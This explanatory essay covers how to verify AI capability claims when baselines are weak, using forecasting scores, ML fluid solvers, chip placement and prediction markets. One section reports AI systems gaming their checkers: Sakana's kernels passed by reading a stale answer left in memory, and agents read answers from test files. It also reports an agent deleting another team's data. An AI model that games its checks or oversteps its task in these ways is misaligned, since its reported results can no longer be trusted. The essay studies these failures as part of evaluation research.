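# Verifying AI capability claims where no strong baseline exists

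## What does a baseline do, and what is lost without one?

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually means comparing its output with something people already trust. A mathematics test comes with an answer key. Evaluators can compare a forecasting system's probabilities with the prices in a busy betting market, or a program's readings of X-rays with the diagnoses of several radiologists. Much of what we learn from a test depends on this comparison, although reports tend to focus on the score. When the comparison is poor or missing, a high score is hard to interpret. People now want to use AI in several areas that lack a good comparison, including forecasts on specialist questions that few people bet on, translations from languages that few people read, and scientific arguments that only a handful of researchers can follow.

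A *capability claim* is a statement that an AI system can reliably do a kind of task, including cases outside the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical version, which it credits to Harding and Sharadin: a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". *Ground truth* means the correct answers, known independently of the system. A *baseline* is the performance that evaluators compare the system against. It is strong if matching it takes real skill, and weak otherwise. An evaluator can have ground truth without a strong baseline. For example, anyone can look up whether it rained in Leeds yesterday, but a rain forecaster compared only with the rule "say it will rain" faces a weak baseline. An evaluator can also have a strong baseline without ground truth, as when two experienced translators set a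 high standard for translating a poem that has no answer key.

The word "reliably" is the hardest part of a capability claim to verify, because nobody observes reliability directly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) is an inference about capability, although people commonly present it as a measurement. The simplest theory behind such scores comes from early twentieth-century educational testing. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε, and assumes that the errors average out to zero. Jo and Wilson think AI systems break that assumption. Rewording a question or changing the surrounding instructions can shift a model's results in a consistent direction, and a benchmark normally contains only one wording of each question. Adding similar questions then makes the score more precise but doesn't remove the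 bias.

### Five rival explanations

A *rival explanation* is a way the system could have succeeded without the claimed ability. Five of them recur wherever baselines are weak:

- A weak baseline: a forecasting system beats the prices in a market where a dozen people have staked a few dollars each.
- Leaked or supplied answers: a model "predicts" an election whose result was in the text it learned from.
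- A lenient checker: a grader who cannot read the original gives a translation full marks because the English is smooth.
- Selection of winners: a company runs forty versions of a trading program and publishes the record of the best one.
- Luck: a system that guesses yes or no gets four questions out of four right, which happens one time in sixteen.

Luck and selection often work together, as particle physicists found in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) recounts how they searched for new particles by plotting counts of events and looking for bumps above a smooth background. Their informal rule accepted a bump of three standard deviations, which had a 0.27% chance of arising by accident at any one point on a graph. But the field produced so many graphs each year that an accidental bump of that size was likely to appear somewhere, so physicists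 raised the threshold to four standard deviations, or 0.0064%. In a thousand places, the old rule would accept about three accidental bumps on average, and the new one about 0.06. A reader who saw only the one striking graph could not have worked out how likely such an accident was, because they would not have known how many other graphs there were.

### A good score with no skill in it

Forecasting shows how a weak baseline flatters a system, because the arithmetic is short. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each question, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference. The average over all questions is the score:

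Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose that only 5% of the events in a set of questions happen, and that a system answers 5% every time. Its squared error is 0.95², or 0.9025, on the 5% of questions where the event happens, and 0.05², or 0.0025, on the other 95%. The average is 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475, which is much better than the 0.25 of a forecaster who always answers 50%. But because the system gave the same answer to every question, it has shown no ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It needed only the overall frequency of the events, which somebody could have supplied.

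Suppose a forecaster can partly tell which events are more likely. Out of 100 such questions, it gives ten a 40% chance, and four of those ten events happen. It gives the other ninety 1%, and one of those events happens. Its Brier score is about 0.034, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% and 0.0475 for always answering 5%. Most of the improvement over 0.25 therefore comes from the events being rare, and only the small drop from 0.0475 to 0.034 reflects the forecaster's skill. Readers can't see that difference if a report compares the system only with coin-flipping. The constant 5% answer is a better baseline, and a price set by many well-informed traders is usually even harder to beat.

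### How much a pass is worth

The same reasoning applies to any test that a system can pass or fail. How strongly a pass supports competence depends on how much more often a competent system passes than an incompetent one. The *likelihood ratio* measures this as the probability of a pass if the system is competent, divided by the probability of a pass if it is not. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of competence by this ratio gives the new odds after a pass.

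Suppose an evaluator is 20% confident that a system is competent, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that a competent system would pass the test 90% of the time. If an incompetent system would pass 60% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.5 (90/60), from 0.25 to 0.375, and raises confidence to 27%. If an incompetent system would pass only 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 18 (90/5), from 0.25 to 4.5, and raises confidence to 82%.

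| | Easy test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Competent system passes | 90% | 90% |
| Incompetent system passes | 60% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 18 |
| Confidence after a pass (from 20%) | 27% | 82% |
| Confidence after a failure (from 20%) | 6% | 3% |

Passing an easy test is poor evidence of competence, but failing one is fairly good evidence of incompetence (bottom row), so the test is still useful as a screen. Seven passes of the easy test multiply to about 17, nearly as much as one pass of the strict test, but only if each pass is independent of the others given the system's competence. A system that passed because the answers had leaked will keep passing for the same reason.

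Educational testers have names for these two kinds of error. Jo and Wilson describe models with a "slip" probability, the chance that someone who has the required skills still answers wrongly, and a "guess" probability, the chance that someone without them answers correctly, by luck or by a shortcut. In the example, the slip probability is 10% and the guess probability is 60% or 5%. A strong baseline, meaning one that an incompetent system would seldom match, is valuable mainly because it limits the guess probability. Without one, the evaluator still has a score but has to estimate the guess probability some other way, and the same pass in the example warrants 27% confidence if that probability is 60% and 82% if it is 5%.

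### Later, by a few people, or by nobody

How much an evaluator can recover depends on who could find out the answer, and when. Sometimes the outcome will be known later, as with a forecast or a diagnosis that the course of the disease will confirm or refute. Sometimes a few people can check the answer now, as with a technical proof or a translation from a language with few bilingual readers. Sometimes nobody can check it directly, as with a proposed reading of an undeciphered script.

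Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, gives medical examples that show how untidy these boundaries are. Imagine a system that detects a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one. If the doctors' labels serve as ground truth, the system's score goes *down*. The patient may develop a visible tumour a year later, which would vindicate the system, but only if somebody goes back to compare, and Manheim doubts that anyone would. Treatment is worse. If a system recommends a drug that doctors believe to be harmful, they will reject the advice and no outcome will ever exist. (A clinical trial could create one, so some answers are beyond checking only because nobody is willing to pay for the check or run the risk.)

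Chess is the standard contrast. According to Manheim, someone measuring chess programs in 1970 could have asked grandmasters to grade the moves. This would have worked until the late 1990s, when it would have started to fail because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Chess programmers avoid this problem by making the programs play one another. The rules decide who has won, so no judge has to be stronger than the players, and the results place every program on one scale. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should take about 91% of the available points. Manheim notes that this method made it possible to see that programs did not become wildly better than the best humans until about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

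The method needs a contest whose winner anyone can recognise. Translation has no such contest, so a judge has to choose between two translations of the same sentence, and the judge may not be competent to do so. Manheim makes an exception for mathematics, where people can check a rigorous proof even if none of them could have found it, but expects superhuman ability to go unnoticed in many fields that lack such a check.

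### The experimenter's regress

Scientists have faced a version of this problem with their own instruments. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that a large, carefully isolated aluminium bar at the University of Maryland was detecting about seven gravitational-wave signals a day. Six other experiments found nothing. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a summary of the sociologist Harry Collins's account, Weber criticised all six, and his own critics found fault with five of them.

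Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, called the difficulty the *experimenter's regress*. Physicists need a good detector to learn whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. To learn whether a detector is good, they need to see whether it gives the correct result. But the correct result depends on whether there are waves, which is the original question. Physicists Collins interviewed used other grounds to trust or dismiss a rival laboratory, such as its size, the prestige of its university and even the experimenter's nationality.

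The obvious way to break the circle is to calibrate the instrument by feeding it a signal of known strength and checking whether it responds. Weber's critics did this and recovered their test pulses, while Weber's method of analysis could not. Collins held that this need not have ended the argument, because a critic could deny that an artificial pulse resembles a gravitational wave. The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin disagrees with Collins's account of the episode. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Franklin argues that the critics had also exchanged data and programs, and had reanalysed their results by Weber's preferred method and still found nothing. Weber, meanwhile, had admitted a programming error that produced spurious coincidences, and had reported matching signals from two detectors in data recorded four hours apart. Franklin concludes that physicists made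 a reasoned judgment, and adds in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is not at all typical of experiments in physics.

Franklin seems to have the stronger case on Weber, because the checks had different weak points and all counted against the same side. Collins's narrower point about calibration still holds, and it applies to AI too. Success on problems with known answers is evidence about problems with unknown answers only to the extent that the two kinds of problem are similar, and that similarity has to be argued for separately.

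The regress can also end. In September 2015, a far more sensitive kind of detector registered a gravitational wave, and mainstream physicists accepted the detection. Physicists then had the baseline that Weber's generation lacked, and Collins (2018) wrote in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that it would now be possible to judge experiments by their outcomes.

### Choosing an expert without being one

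In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Most of them help only a little. A novice can notice that only one side keeps answering objections, but a practised debater can create that impression too. Additional experts add nothing if they would repeat a colleague's opinion whether or not it was true. Evidence of interest or bias is easier to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors.

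Goldman thinks a novice's best hope of judging experts is their track record. A novice cannot assess a claim that takes expertise to check, but some claims become checkable by anyone as time passes. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special way of knowing, even if the novice has no idea what it is. This inference is strongest when the probability of guessing correctly is low, as when a doctor has to pick one effective medicine from tens of thousands. A novice who has verified a few experts in this way can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

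Goldman admits that a novice will seldom have access to an expert's track record; a juror, for instance, cannot investigate the expert witnesses. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and argues that applying the five criteria itself takes expertise. For example, if new brake pads work, that shows the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy adds that where a track record is plain to everyone, the dispute has usually ended already. That seems right for long public disputes such as the one over climate change, but it is less persuasive for a new AI system, whose record may be thin only because nobody has collected it yet.

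Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes fields where outsiders can't use track records to identify experts. Some fields are "obvious", meaning that an outsider can judge their results. Planes rarely crash, for example, so a passenger has reason to trust aeronautical engineering and the licences it issues. Other fields are "subtle", such as number theory, where a good proof looks the same to Nguyen's untrained eye as machine-made nonsense. Outsiders may still have indirect grounds to trust a subtle field if it is linked to an obvious one. They can trust particle physicists, for example, because nuclear engineers rely on particle physics and their reactors run. A *cognitive island* is a field with no test that outsiders can judge and no link to a field that has one, so recognising expertise in it requires expertise. Nguyen suggests morality and aesthetics as likely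 examples, and allows that perfect islands may not exist, although some fields come close enough to cause the same problem for a time.

Even on an island, people with partial expertise can judge an adviser by more than whether the adviser agrees with them. Nguyen imagines an adviser who keeps producing new arguments that the student, on reflection, recognises as better than their own. The student can reasonably conclude that the adviser knows more. People with some competence in a field might recognise a more capable AI system in the same way.

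Nguyen acknowledges that the method has limits. It does not help a complete novice. It cannot produce a public licence, meaning a way of ranking experts that all sides accept, since people with different starting views will pick different experts. It can also fail even when everyone is diligent and honest. Someone with badly flawed judgment will choose advisers who share the flaws, take their agreement as confirmation, and grow more confident, a process Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. This would happen to a developer who knows a language poorly and picks reviewers because they approve of the same translations the developer does, and hiring more reviewers in the same way would make it worse.

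## How can a weak test make a system look able?

The best evidence of what a weak test can hide comes from cases where someone later repeated the test with a better comparison or a stricter checker. Several of these cases are from computing, where outsiders can often rerun a published result on their own machines.

### Faster than a slow method

Engineers describe moving fluids with partial differential equations, which relate changes in quantities such as pressure and velocity across space and time. They can seldom solve these exactly, so they use numerical solvers, programs that typically divide space into a grid and compute an approximate answer for each cell. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the same answers faster, and some have reported speed-ups of a thousand times or more.

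McGreivy and Hakim reviewed these reports in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024). They searched the publications of every researcher they knew of in the field, adding co-authors as they found relevant work, and every article that cited either of two key papers. They found 358 candidates. In 82 of these, researchers had compared a machine-learning solver with a standard solver on a fluid-related equation, measuring either its speed or the computation it needed. In 76 of those 82, they claimed that machine learning did better.

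McGreivy and Hakim judged the 76 claims by two rules. A fair comparison must be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver must be an efficient one for the equation. The first rule matters because standard solvers can also trade accuracy for speed. Without it, McGreivy and Hakim point out, a method could appear to be orders of magnitude faster than itself. Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.1%, and a neural network takes one second to reach an error of 2%. The network looks 100 times faster, but on a coarser grid the standard solver might reach 2% in half a second. The network would then take twice as long for the same accuracy.

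Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule. Another two may have done so, and 14 had a strong baseline. The articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements. McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with better standard solvers, and in seven the better solver beat the neural network. Four of the ten show how far the results moved:

| Problem | Reported result for the neural network | Result against a stronger baseline |
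|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow in two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Burgers' equation, a simplified model of flow | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Advection (a substance carried along by a flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation in two dimensions | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simple geometries, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The 79% figure is more reliable because McGreivy and Hakim gave an article the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure, although other specialists might disagree with them about which solvers are efficient. Their search ended on April 1, 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to solvers developed since then.

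The same review found signs that researchers across the field were selectively reporting favorable results. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 articles with a random sample of 60 about "physics-informed" neural networks, which specialists already knew to be slower than standard solvers at this kind of problem. In the first group, 80% of abstracts mentioned speed or computing requirements relative to standard solvers, compared with 8% in the second. Someone who read only the abstracts would therefore have learned about most of the wins and very few of the losses, even if every statement had been accurate.

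### A checker that found the right answer in the wrong place

A *kernel* is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on the graphics processors that run AI models. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's processors using the CUDA platform. A simple test of a new kernel runs the same operation in PyTorch, a standard software library, checks that the two outputs match, and compares the times.

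In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations. Users of the social network X reran some of the kernels almost at once. One user, main_horse, found that a kernel with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than PyTorch. The kernel passed the correctness check only if PyTorch ran first.

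The order mattered because the checker ran PyTorch first to get the correct answer, and the new kernel's output could then occupy memory that still held that answer. If a kernel skipped much of the work, the old numbers stayed in place and the checker accepted them as the kernel's output. Lucas Beyer, a researcher then at OpenAI, added that Sakana's own benchmarks had given wildly different results for the same code, which should have been a warning. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited memory to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologised, tightened the checker and said it would revise its paper.

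PyTorch was a reasonable baseline here, but the check that the kernel had done the work was faulty. This inflated the measured speed, because a program that does almost nothing finishes quickly.

Later developers took more care. *CUDA Agent* (2026), which mentions hacking in earlier work, describes an agent that cannot alter the checking scripts, call PyTorch's ready-made functions or search the web. Its checker compares outputs on five random inputs and averages repeated timings. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) lets its agents edit only the kernel and claims this ensures that all measured gains come from the kernel. That claim seems too strong, because Sakana's kernels exploited the checker without editing it. Extra inputs would not have helped either if PyTorch had left a fresh correct answer in memory each time. Running the kernel before PyTorch, or overwriting the memory just before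 the kernel runs, closes that loophole.

The rule against ready-made functions addresses a different shortcut. *CudaForge* (2025) reports that another system, CUDA-L1, often returned PyTorch's official implementations instead of writing better kernels. A correctness check won't catch this because the output is correct. But the output is evidence only that the system can find the existing answer.

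### Google's chip layouts and the choice of baseline

Researchers can also disagree for years about which baseline is the right one. A computer chip contains large ready-made blocks, called macros, which are often memory, along with a great many tiny standard cells. Where engineers put the macros affects the chip's speed, power use and size. Google researchers described a system for placing them in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and Mirhoseini and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2021. Google later called it AlphaChip. It learns by trial and reward, putting macros on a grid one at a time. Another program then arranges the standard cells, and the system receives a score based on a *proxy cost*. With the weights that outside researchers later used, this was:

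proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

A lower proxy value is better. The proxy is a quick substitute for the chip's final timing, power and area, which engineers learn only after running much slower design software.

The *Nature* paper reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts on all key measures. It also reported better results than RePlAce, an academic placement program, and *simulated annealing*, a method from the 1980s. Simulated annealing makes random changes and keeps the improvements. It also accepts some changes that make the result worse, but fewer of them as it runs.

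Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) challenged the comparison in a conference paper, which they later expanded into a journal article, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. Cheng and Kahng had a stake in the matter because they had helped write RePlAce. The group mainly objected that a properly built annealer is a much stronger baseline than the one in *Nature*. Their latest annealer allows more kinds of move and runs 80 searches in parallel. Nine times during the run, it replaces all the other layouts with copies of the best eight.

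Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not tested the published method. The *Nature* system had trained on 20 other chip blocks before its main tests, but the critics' copy had no prior training. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. The critics had also used 26 parallel processes to gather experience instead of 512, stopped some training runs too early, and tested on older chip technologies (45 and 12 nanometres, compared with less than 7 in *Nature*).

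These were serious objections to the 2023 experiments. In the expanded article, Cheng and colleagues respond by using the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, raising the number of processes to 256, doubling the recommended amount of training and adding 7-nanometre designs. Across nine combinations of design and technology, the annealer beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on proxy cost in six and on final wirelength in seven, while AlphaChip did better on a measure of late signals in six. On one large design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours and the annealer about 900, counting one graphics processor as ten CPUs. Pre-training did allow AlphaChip to handle a 532-macro design on which training from scratch had failed.

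Some of these wins may be luck. On one small design, AlphaChip beat the annealer, with signals late by a total of 105 nanoseconds against 141. But when Cheng and colleagues ran the annealer on that design from ten random starting points, its average was 94 nanoseconds. The proxy cost is also a doubtful measure of success. Its rank correlation was only 0.09 with late signals and 0.40 with final wirelength, where 1 is perfect agreement. Goldie and colleagues accept that such proxies are often only weakly correlated with the real objective, and note that language models also learn from a noisy proxy, predicting the next word.

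Google's best evidence comes from designs that outsiders cannot see. In May 2020 it ran a blind comparison on 20 blocks of its own AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts. Google then used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of manufactured chips, including 25 in Trillium. *Nature* investigated complaints about the original paper and in 2024 published an addendum that, according to Goldie and colleagues, upheld the work.

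The blind study is stronger evidence than any proxy cost, but it compared AlphaChip with human experts and commercial programs, not with annealing. The designs are secret, so outsiders can't run a better annealer on the same 20 blocks, check whether those blocks happened to suit AlphaChip, or judge how good the human layouts were. Licences prohibited Google from publicly comparing its system with the commercial programs. Google's engineers trusted the layouts enough to manufacture them, which is some evidence of their quality in a multibillion-dollar project, but it doesn't show how another method would have done on the same blocks.

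Some of the critics' material was not public either. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the circuit files behind some of the 2023 results and did not receive them. The 12-nanometre designs are proprietary. Cheng and colleagues have since released much more of their material. They say that as of November 2025 nobody outside Google had published a successful reproduction of the *Nature* claims.

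The critics now have the better case on the public designs, because a well-built annealer matches or beats AlphaChip on most measures with a fraction of the compute. Google may still be right that AlphaChip produced better layouts for Google's own chips than its engineers did. Both can be true because the two sides compared AlphaChip with different baselines on different designs.

### How often agents exploit their checkers

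Sakana's system exploited its checker without anyone intending it to. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The security startup Gray Swan began publishing reward hacking rates for current AI agents in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 software environments, and the testers ran each variant five times. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%).

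An average over 25 scenarios can hide frequent cheating in one of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and the average would be of little use to someone whose work resembled that scenario. Gray Swan also counts bad behaviour that isn't an attempt to fool a scorer and wouldn't necessarily inflate a test score. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

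In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much cheating inflates test scores. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 records. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. More than a third of the passes therefore came from shortcuts such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the testing system's files. Some scores were as much as five times too high.

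Instructions reduced cheating, but not enough to make the scores trustworthy. Under the strictest warning, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tests by cheating, and four cheated more under some warnings. The models also shifted from searching the web towards probing the testing system, so an evaluator who watched only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

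Cheating rates also depend on the task and on what the agents have seen. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding by the testing organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A model's cheating rate when it works alone may therefore be a poor predictor of how often it cheats in a team.

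Counts of cheating can also be wrong, because the methods used to detect it are fallible. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search records of agents' actions, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Kouremetis mentions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. NIST had people confirm each case its software flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch cheats the software missed. NIST warns that its figures describe what the tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. Efroni tries to avoid this problem by building known loopholes into tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one, though an agent may still find others.

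### What to ask about a claimed win

A reader who cannot rerun an experiment can still ask who chose the baseline and why. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that researchers explain in writing why their standard solver is efficient, compare several solvers, and consult specialists if unsure. An article without this explanation may still make a fair comparison, but readers have little reason to assume so, particularly if the claimed improvement is very large.

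It also helps to know who tuned the baseline, because people usually put more effort into their own method than into the one they hope to beat. In the chip dispute, each side accused the other of running a poor version of its opponent's method. One remedy is to ask the opponent for help, since a baseline tuned by people who want it to win is much harder to dismiss. Goldie and colleagues say they corresponded extensively with Kahng about the right settings for RePlAce before publishing in *Nature*, and complain that the critics did not consult them in return, though Cheng and colleagues did consult other Google engineers and thank them.

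Finally, a reader can ask what an entry with no ability would score. For Sakana's checker, the entry to try was a kernel that did nothing, which might have passed with a very large speed-up. For the fluid equations, it was the standard solver on a coarser grid. For a forecasting system, it would be a program that copies the market price.

Google's chip placement process used an approximate layout from commercial software to help group the standard cells, and the critics wondered whether this gave the learning system part of the answer. Their 2023 experiments suggested that the initial layout could improve wirelength by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues removed the layout and saw no loss of quality. When Cheng and colleagues repeated their own test on a newer version of the system, the final measurements hardly changed.

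## What does it prove when an AI beats a prediction market?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a particular event happens. If a contract costs 30 cents, traders are treating the event as roughly 30% likely. Kalshi opened in 2021 as the first such market with a federal licence in the United States, and it takes bets on subjects from elections to the next day's temperature. An AI system that keeps making money there has beaten the estimates of people who risked their own money, without anyone having to write an answer key. How much this proves depends on which prices it beat and how.

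*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported a startup founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is about a 57,000-fold gain, but the essay also calls it 100,000-fold, which would have produced $3.5 million. Alexander believes the founder but gives no trading records.

### Could it have been luck?

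Suppose that every price on Kalshi were fair, meaning that a contract costing *p* dollars pays $1 with probability *p*, given everything the trader could have known. The buyer gains 1 − *p* with probability *p* and loses *p* with probability 1 − *p*, so the average gain is:

*p*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)*p* = 0

A trader can combine such bets in any way, doubling up after losses or stopping after wins, and the average final balance will still equal the starting balance. Say a trader starts with *W* and stops if the account ever reaches *kW*, which happens with probability *q*. Because the account can't fall below zero, the average final balance is at least *q* × *kW*. It also equals *W*, so *q* is at most 1/*k*.

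The chance of a 57,000-fold gain is therefore at most one in 57,000, and fees make it smaller. A trader could get close to that limit by betting everything on a 1-cent contract, then all the winnings on another, and then all of those winnings on a 17-cent contract. A trader who made hundreds of modest bets would have a much smaller chance, which is one reason the trading records would be useful.

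Luck is thus a poor explanation if someone had picked out the account in advance, but a better one if Alexander heard about the account because it was the luckiest of many. If 57,000 people had each gambled $35 as recklessly as possible at fair prices, about one of them would have ended up with $2 million. Unless there were tens of thousands of such attempts, the result, if true, means that Kalshi's prices were beatable.

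The bound is of little use for smaller gains. Another founder told Alexander about beating the stock market by 25%. At fair prices, the chance of a 25% gain can be as high as 1/1.25, or 80%.

### Why some prices are easy to beat

A beatable price is a weak baseline, and the founder's own remarks suggest that Kalshi had many such prices. He told Alexander that he could not repeat his result because his AI had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar AIs were now competing for the rest. The first thousandfold gain would have brought the account only to $35,000, so much of its proportional growth could have come from markets too small to interest a professional trader.

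*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) provides the best evidence on Kalshi's prices, drawn from 46,282 contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. Prices were informative and became more accurate as a market approached its close. But cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied. People who paid 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. Economists call this pattern the *favourite–longshot bias*. At low prices, a small error in the probability can cause a large loss. For example, buyers of a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time lose 40% of their stake on average. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the losses with a model in which traders disagree moderately and overestimate small chances a little, so that on average they see a 5% chance as 9%.

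Returns also depended on who had set the price. On Kalshi, a *maker* posts an offer and waits, and a *taker* accepts an existing offer. Takers lost 31.5% on the average contract and makers lost 9.6%, but makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6%. A program could have earned that 2.6% by offering to buy favourites, without knowing anything about the events. This alone would not explain the founder's result. An account that grew by 2.6% per round would need about 427 rounds to multiply 57,000-fold, or two rounds a day for seven months with the whole balance at stake each time. Kalshi has also charged makers fees since April 2025.

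Most of these markets were small. The median contract attracted $8,982 in total stakes, even after Bürgi and colleagues excluded those with less than $1,000. In their example of a market on inflation, a buyer could get only $33.60 worth of contracts at the best price. When they divided the markets into five groups by trading volume, they found the bias in all five, and it was clearly stronger only in the group with the lowest volume. They suggest that professionals had stayed away because even the busiest markets were small by financial standards, because returns on individual contracts varied enormously, and perhaps because nobody had documented the bias.

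FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026) gives some idea of how small markets limit a forecaster. FutureSearch, the company behind the 25% claim, sells AI forecasts, so this is a vendor's account of its own product. On February 26, 2026, its system forecast 153 Kalshi markets and found 24 where it disagreed with the price enough to bet. The company placed no real trades. It gave the system an imaginary $100,000 and checked Kalshi's *order book*, the list of available offers, to see how much the system could have bought at acceptable prices. The system could have invested only about half the money and completed only eight of the 24 bets in full.

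The largest disagreement was over whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets that month. The market put the chance at 6% and the system put it at 45%, but there were only $60 worth of acceptable offers. At 6 cents a contract, $60 buys 1,000 contracts, so a correct forecast would have earned about $940. Bets like that could have multiplied a $35 account many times over but would hardly have changed the balance of a $2 million account. A price that nobody is willing to trade at in quantity may also be wrong simply because nobody has bothered to correct it.

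### Telling forecasting from other ways to profit

Beating Kalshi's prices does not require good forecasts. Suppose a maker is offering a contract at 40 cents when a court ruling makes the event nearly certain. A program that reads the ruling within two seconds can profit from its speed by buying the contract before the maker cancels the out-of-date offer, which traders call a *stale quote*. *Arbitrage* requires no forecast. If exactly one of five candidates must win, and a contract on each costs 19 cents, a trader can buy all five for 95 cents and collect $1 whoever wins. Exchanges also sometimes pay traders to post offers. These payments invalidate the 1/*k* bound, which assumes that no outside money enters the account.

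A full trading record would go a long way towards separating these explanations:

| Source of profit | What the trading record would contain |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | Prices that move towards the AI's estimate over days or weeks, on many subjects |
| Stale quotes | Purchases just after news, followed by price jumps within minutes |
| Arbitrage | Groups of purchases that pay the same amount whatever happens |
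| Favourite–longshot bias | Mostly expensive contracts, with profits that a simple rule could match |
| Incentive payments | Credits from the exchange that do not depend on who was right |

Later prices are especially useful because an evaluator does not have to wait for the events to happen. If the AI buys at 40 cents and the price is 55 cents a week later, other traders have moved toward its estimate. The evaluator can also recalculate each profit as if the AI had bought an hour later, which should remove most of the profit that came from speed and keep most of the profit that came from better judgment. Both checks can fail in a thin market, where the AI's own purchase may have moved the price or other traders may have copied it.

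If an AI's profits stop growing once it bets thousands of dollars at a time, it may still be a good forecaster that has run out of people to bet against. If its profits keep growing in busy markets, it is beating prices that other traders had good reason to correct. An evaluator should still split the profits by subject, because profits made only on cryptocurrency prices are little evidence that the AI can forecast elections.

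### Matching people who saw the price

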